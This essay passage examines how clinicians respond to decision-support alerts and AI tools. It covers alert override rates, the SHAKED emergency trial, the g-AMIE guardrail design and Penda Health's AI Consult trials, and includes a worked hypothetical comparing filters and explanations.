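Most of the evidence comes from older alerts that follow fixed rules. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug-interaction warnings, with a range of 49% to 96% across health systems. It also describes a large hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classified 92% of these as insignificant, which leaves about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, cutting alerts by 75%. Even if the new version kept all four significant alerts, about eight of the remaining 12 would still have been insignificant.

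False alarms can also change how clinicians respond to true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss alerts that could have prevented harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the nurses described their own vigilance, and a busy ward could both produce more alerts and tire the nurses.

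Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may duplicate another, or the clinician may know of an exception. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible if one reading may be misleading.

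*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a lower override rate, 37% (882 of 2,361), for alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts about patients with a record of taking such painkillers before, but about 4% of the rest. They probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. A hospital would have to review the individual cases to find out how often they were right.

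### An AI that doctors stopped opening

A tool that doctors open on demand doesn't interrupt them, but they may stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, an emergency department tool built on several language models. The trial lasted four weeks and covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Even so, use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

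The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about a fifth of them four hours later. Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, which may explain the pattern within a shift, but not a fall over four weeks, unless the shifts also became longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool wasn't worth the time for routine patients. The odds of opening it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, which fits the idea that people consult an AI when they expect it to be worth the effort.

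Clinicians may also stop reading explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate. The clinicians valued explanations mainly when deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less once they knew it well. They weren't much concerned when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the interviews was accurate, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to a false one. If they had stopped reading explanations by then, they would miss any that revealed the error.

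### Four designs and a thousand decisions

This example shows how these designs reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 850 of them. The rates below are hypothetical.

- With bare advice, users follow 92% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones.
- A persuasive explanation raises these rates to 95% and 70%.
- An explanation that helps users judge leaves the first rate at 92% and lowers the second to 50%.
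- A filter withholds 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Users treat the remaining answers like bare advice and are right 65% of the time when the filter withholds an answer.

The team accuracy formula gives the results for the first three designs, but calculating the filter's result takes an extra step. The filter withholds 90 wrong answers and about 43 right ones, leaving 60 wrong and about 808 right. Users follow 743 of the right answers, override 21 of the wrong ones and make 86 correct decisions without advice, for a total of 850 correct decisions.

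| | Correct decisions | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 83.5% | 98 | 68 | 0 |
| Explanation that persuades | 85.3% | 105 | 43 | 0 |
| Explanation that helps users judge | 85.7% | 75 | 68 | 0 |
| Filter | 85.0% | 39 | 65 | 46 |

All three safeguards improve accuracy by about two points, but the persuasive explanation leads users to follow nearly three times as many wrong answers as the filter does. For 1,000 answers, the explanations would take about five and a half hours to read if each took 20 seconds. The filter would take about four and a half hours if each withheld answer added two minutes of work for the user.

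### Which mistake is worse?

The best design depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that following wrong advice does *w* times as much harm as any other wrong decision. Then

total harm = other wrong decisions + *w* × wrong advice followed.

| Harm from following wrong advice, compared with other mistakes | Half | Equal | Double | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 117 | 166 | 263 | 556 |
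| Explanation that persuades | **95** | 148 | 253 | 568 |
| Explanation that helps users judge | 106 | **143** | 218 | 443 |
| Filter | 130 | 150 | **189** | **306** |

The persuasive explanation does the least harm when *w* is below 0.85, and the filter does the least when *w* is above about 1.2. The low range might apply to an AI that looks for cancer in scans, if its mistakes are mostly false alarms that lead only to another scan, but a doctor who rejects a correct warning leaves a cancer untreated. The high range might apply to an AI that recommends risky drugs. When *w* is above 3.4, the persuasive explanation does more harm than no explanation.

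The filter's result depends heavily on how often users are right without advice. It would be the most accurate of the four if users were right in more than 70% of the withheld cases, but less accurate than bare advice if they were right in fewer than 53%. The kind of mistake also matters, since clinicians in the respiratory failure trial missed more treatment when the AI abstained. The filter would do more total harm than bare advice if the 46 mistakes made without advice were over a third more harmful than the others.

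### Filtering first, then explaining

A developer could combine the two safeguards. At the same illustrative rates, 93% of the answers that users see after filtering are right. Adding the explanation that helps users judge the answers would raise accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9% and reduce the number of wrong answers followed from 39 to 30. Adding the persuasive explanation would raise accuracy to 87.1%, with 42 wrong answers followed. Persuasion helps more after filtering because fewer of the answers users see are wrong. But if following a wrong answer is more than about twice as harmful as other mistakes, the explanation that helps users judge is still the better addition.

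This calculation assumes that explanations work as well on the errors a filter misses as on other errors, but the missed errors may be the hardest to spot, so the combination has to be tested with users. Two projects have tried versions of it in very different settings.

### A filter for patients and reasons for doctors

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text and then passes the case to a doctor. The system must not give patients individualized medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. One AI agent conducts the interview. Another, the guardrail agent, checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, making up to three attempts. This filter removes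 advice without testing whether it is right, and the patient receives advice only after a doctor has approved it.

After the interview, the system writes a note for the doctor with the patient's account, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, reasons for each and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can edit both, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The transcript appears beside the note, so the doctor can check many of the stated reasons. In one case, the system overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and its note rated gallbladder inflammation less likely because that pain was supposedly absent. A doctor could catch that mistake by reading what the patient had written.

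The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The actors also went through each scenario with an early-career primary care doctor and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who were under the same ban on giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and independent doctors rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
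|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and the researchers warn that the comparison probably underestimates them. The trial also didn't test g-AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it doesn't show how much the filter added beyond the interviewing agent's existing instructions not to give advice.

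The doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in only 6.7%. Part of this gap may be statistical, because diagnoses that start with high ratings have more room to fall than to rise. The doctors were better at correcting details the system had invented, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up. But the independent raters thought the doctors had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

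Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies could account for some of the saving. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human clinicians, probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, reviewing doctors said that editing the notes was mentally demanding.

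### What counts as advice?

The guardrail agent needs a clear line between advice and other conversation, but people do not fully agree on where to draw it. During development, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations, with 80% agreement. The developers then used the average ratings of the two students who agreed most as the correct answers, and the underlying model matched these about 96% of the time. That figure would probably have been lower if the developers had kept the third student's ratings.

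In the trial, only one evaluator judged whether each interview contained advice, so the 90.0% could have been different with another evaluator. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is a sort of recommendation, though a harmless one. The evaluators found that none of g-AMIE's interviews "definitely" contained advice, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by doctors.

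A strict filter also withholds information patients want. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities. The actors still preferred g-AMIE to the human clinicians, but a frightened patient might mind waiting for an answer more than an actor does.

### An AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the usual roles are reversed: clinicians make the decisions and a tool called AI Consult checks them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool. Most of Penda's care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Whenever a clinician finishes an important section of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far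 and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

If a doctor entered pneumonia and antibiotics for the 82-year-old, such a tool could prompt the doctor to consider heart failure before treatment began. Because it reviews the whole record, it can flag omissions as well as harmful decisions. For example, Penda set the tool to show a red alert whenever vital signs were missing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri says the tool helped her notice an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

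Penda had to work hard to keep the alerts tolerable. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In tests, the automatic version produced so many red alerts about incomplete patient histories that Penda relaxed the threshold. Because of a software fault, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another. Checking the plan as the patient left for the pharmacy was too late, because clinicians had already explained it and found it awkward to take back. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice is of little use after the decision has been made.

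### Errors before and after coaching

The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
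|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

These are relative reductions, measured after a first month in which the clinicians got used to the tool. They imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so errors remained very common. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

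In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes.

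The colours were only a rough guide to treatment errors. The physicians found such errors in 68% of visits where the treatment alert was still red at the end, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician could therefore reasonably feel reassured by a green tick even when the physicians found an error in the treatment. For tests, the colour had no clear relationship to the error rate.

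### Did patients recover more often?

In that study, 3.8% of patients treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of those treated without it said about a week later that they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test of patients' outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

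The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers did find that clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Most patients at these clinics recover within two weeks anyway, so better decisions may change the outcome for only a few.

The two studies found different effects on visit length. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was mostly in visits where the tool ran many checks. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. By then the clinics had used the tool for months, which may have made it quicker to use, but the trial also included no coaching or incentives for clinicians to act on the tool's alerts.

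The later trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They were far more responsive than the clinicians who overrode a median of 87% of drug-interaction warnings, perhaps because AI Consult reserves red for its most serious concerns. But the panel considered their responses justified in only 28.4% of cases, so they seem to have disregarded a lot of good advice. Neither study tested alerts without reasons, so it is unknown whether the reasons made clinicians more likely to act.
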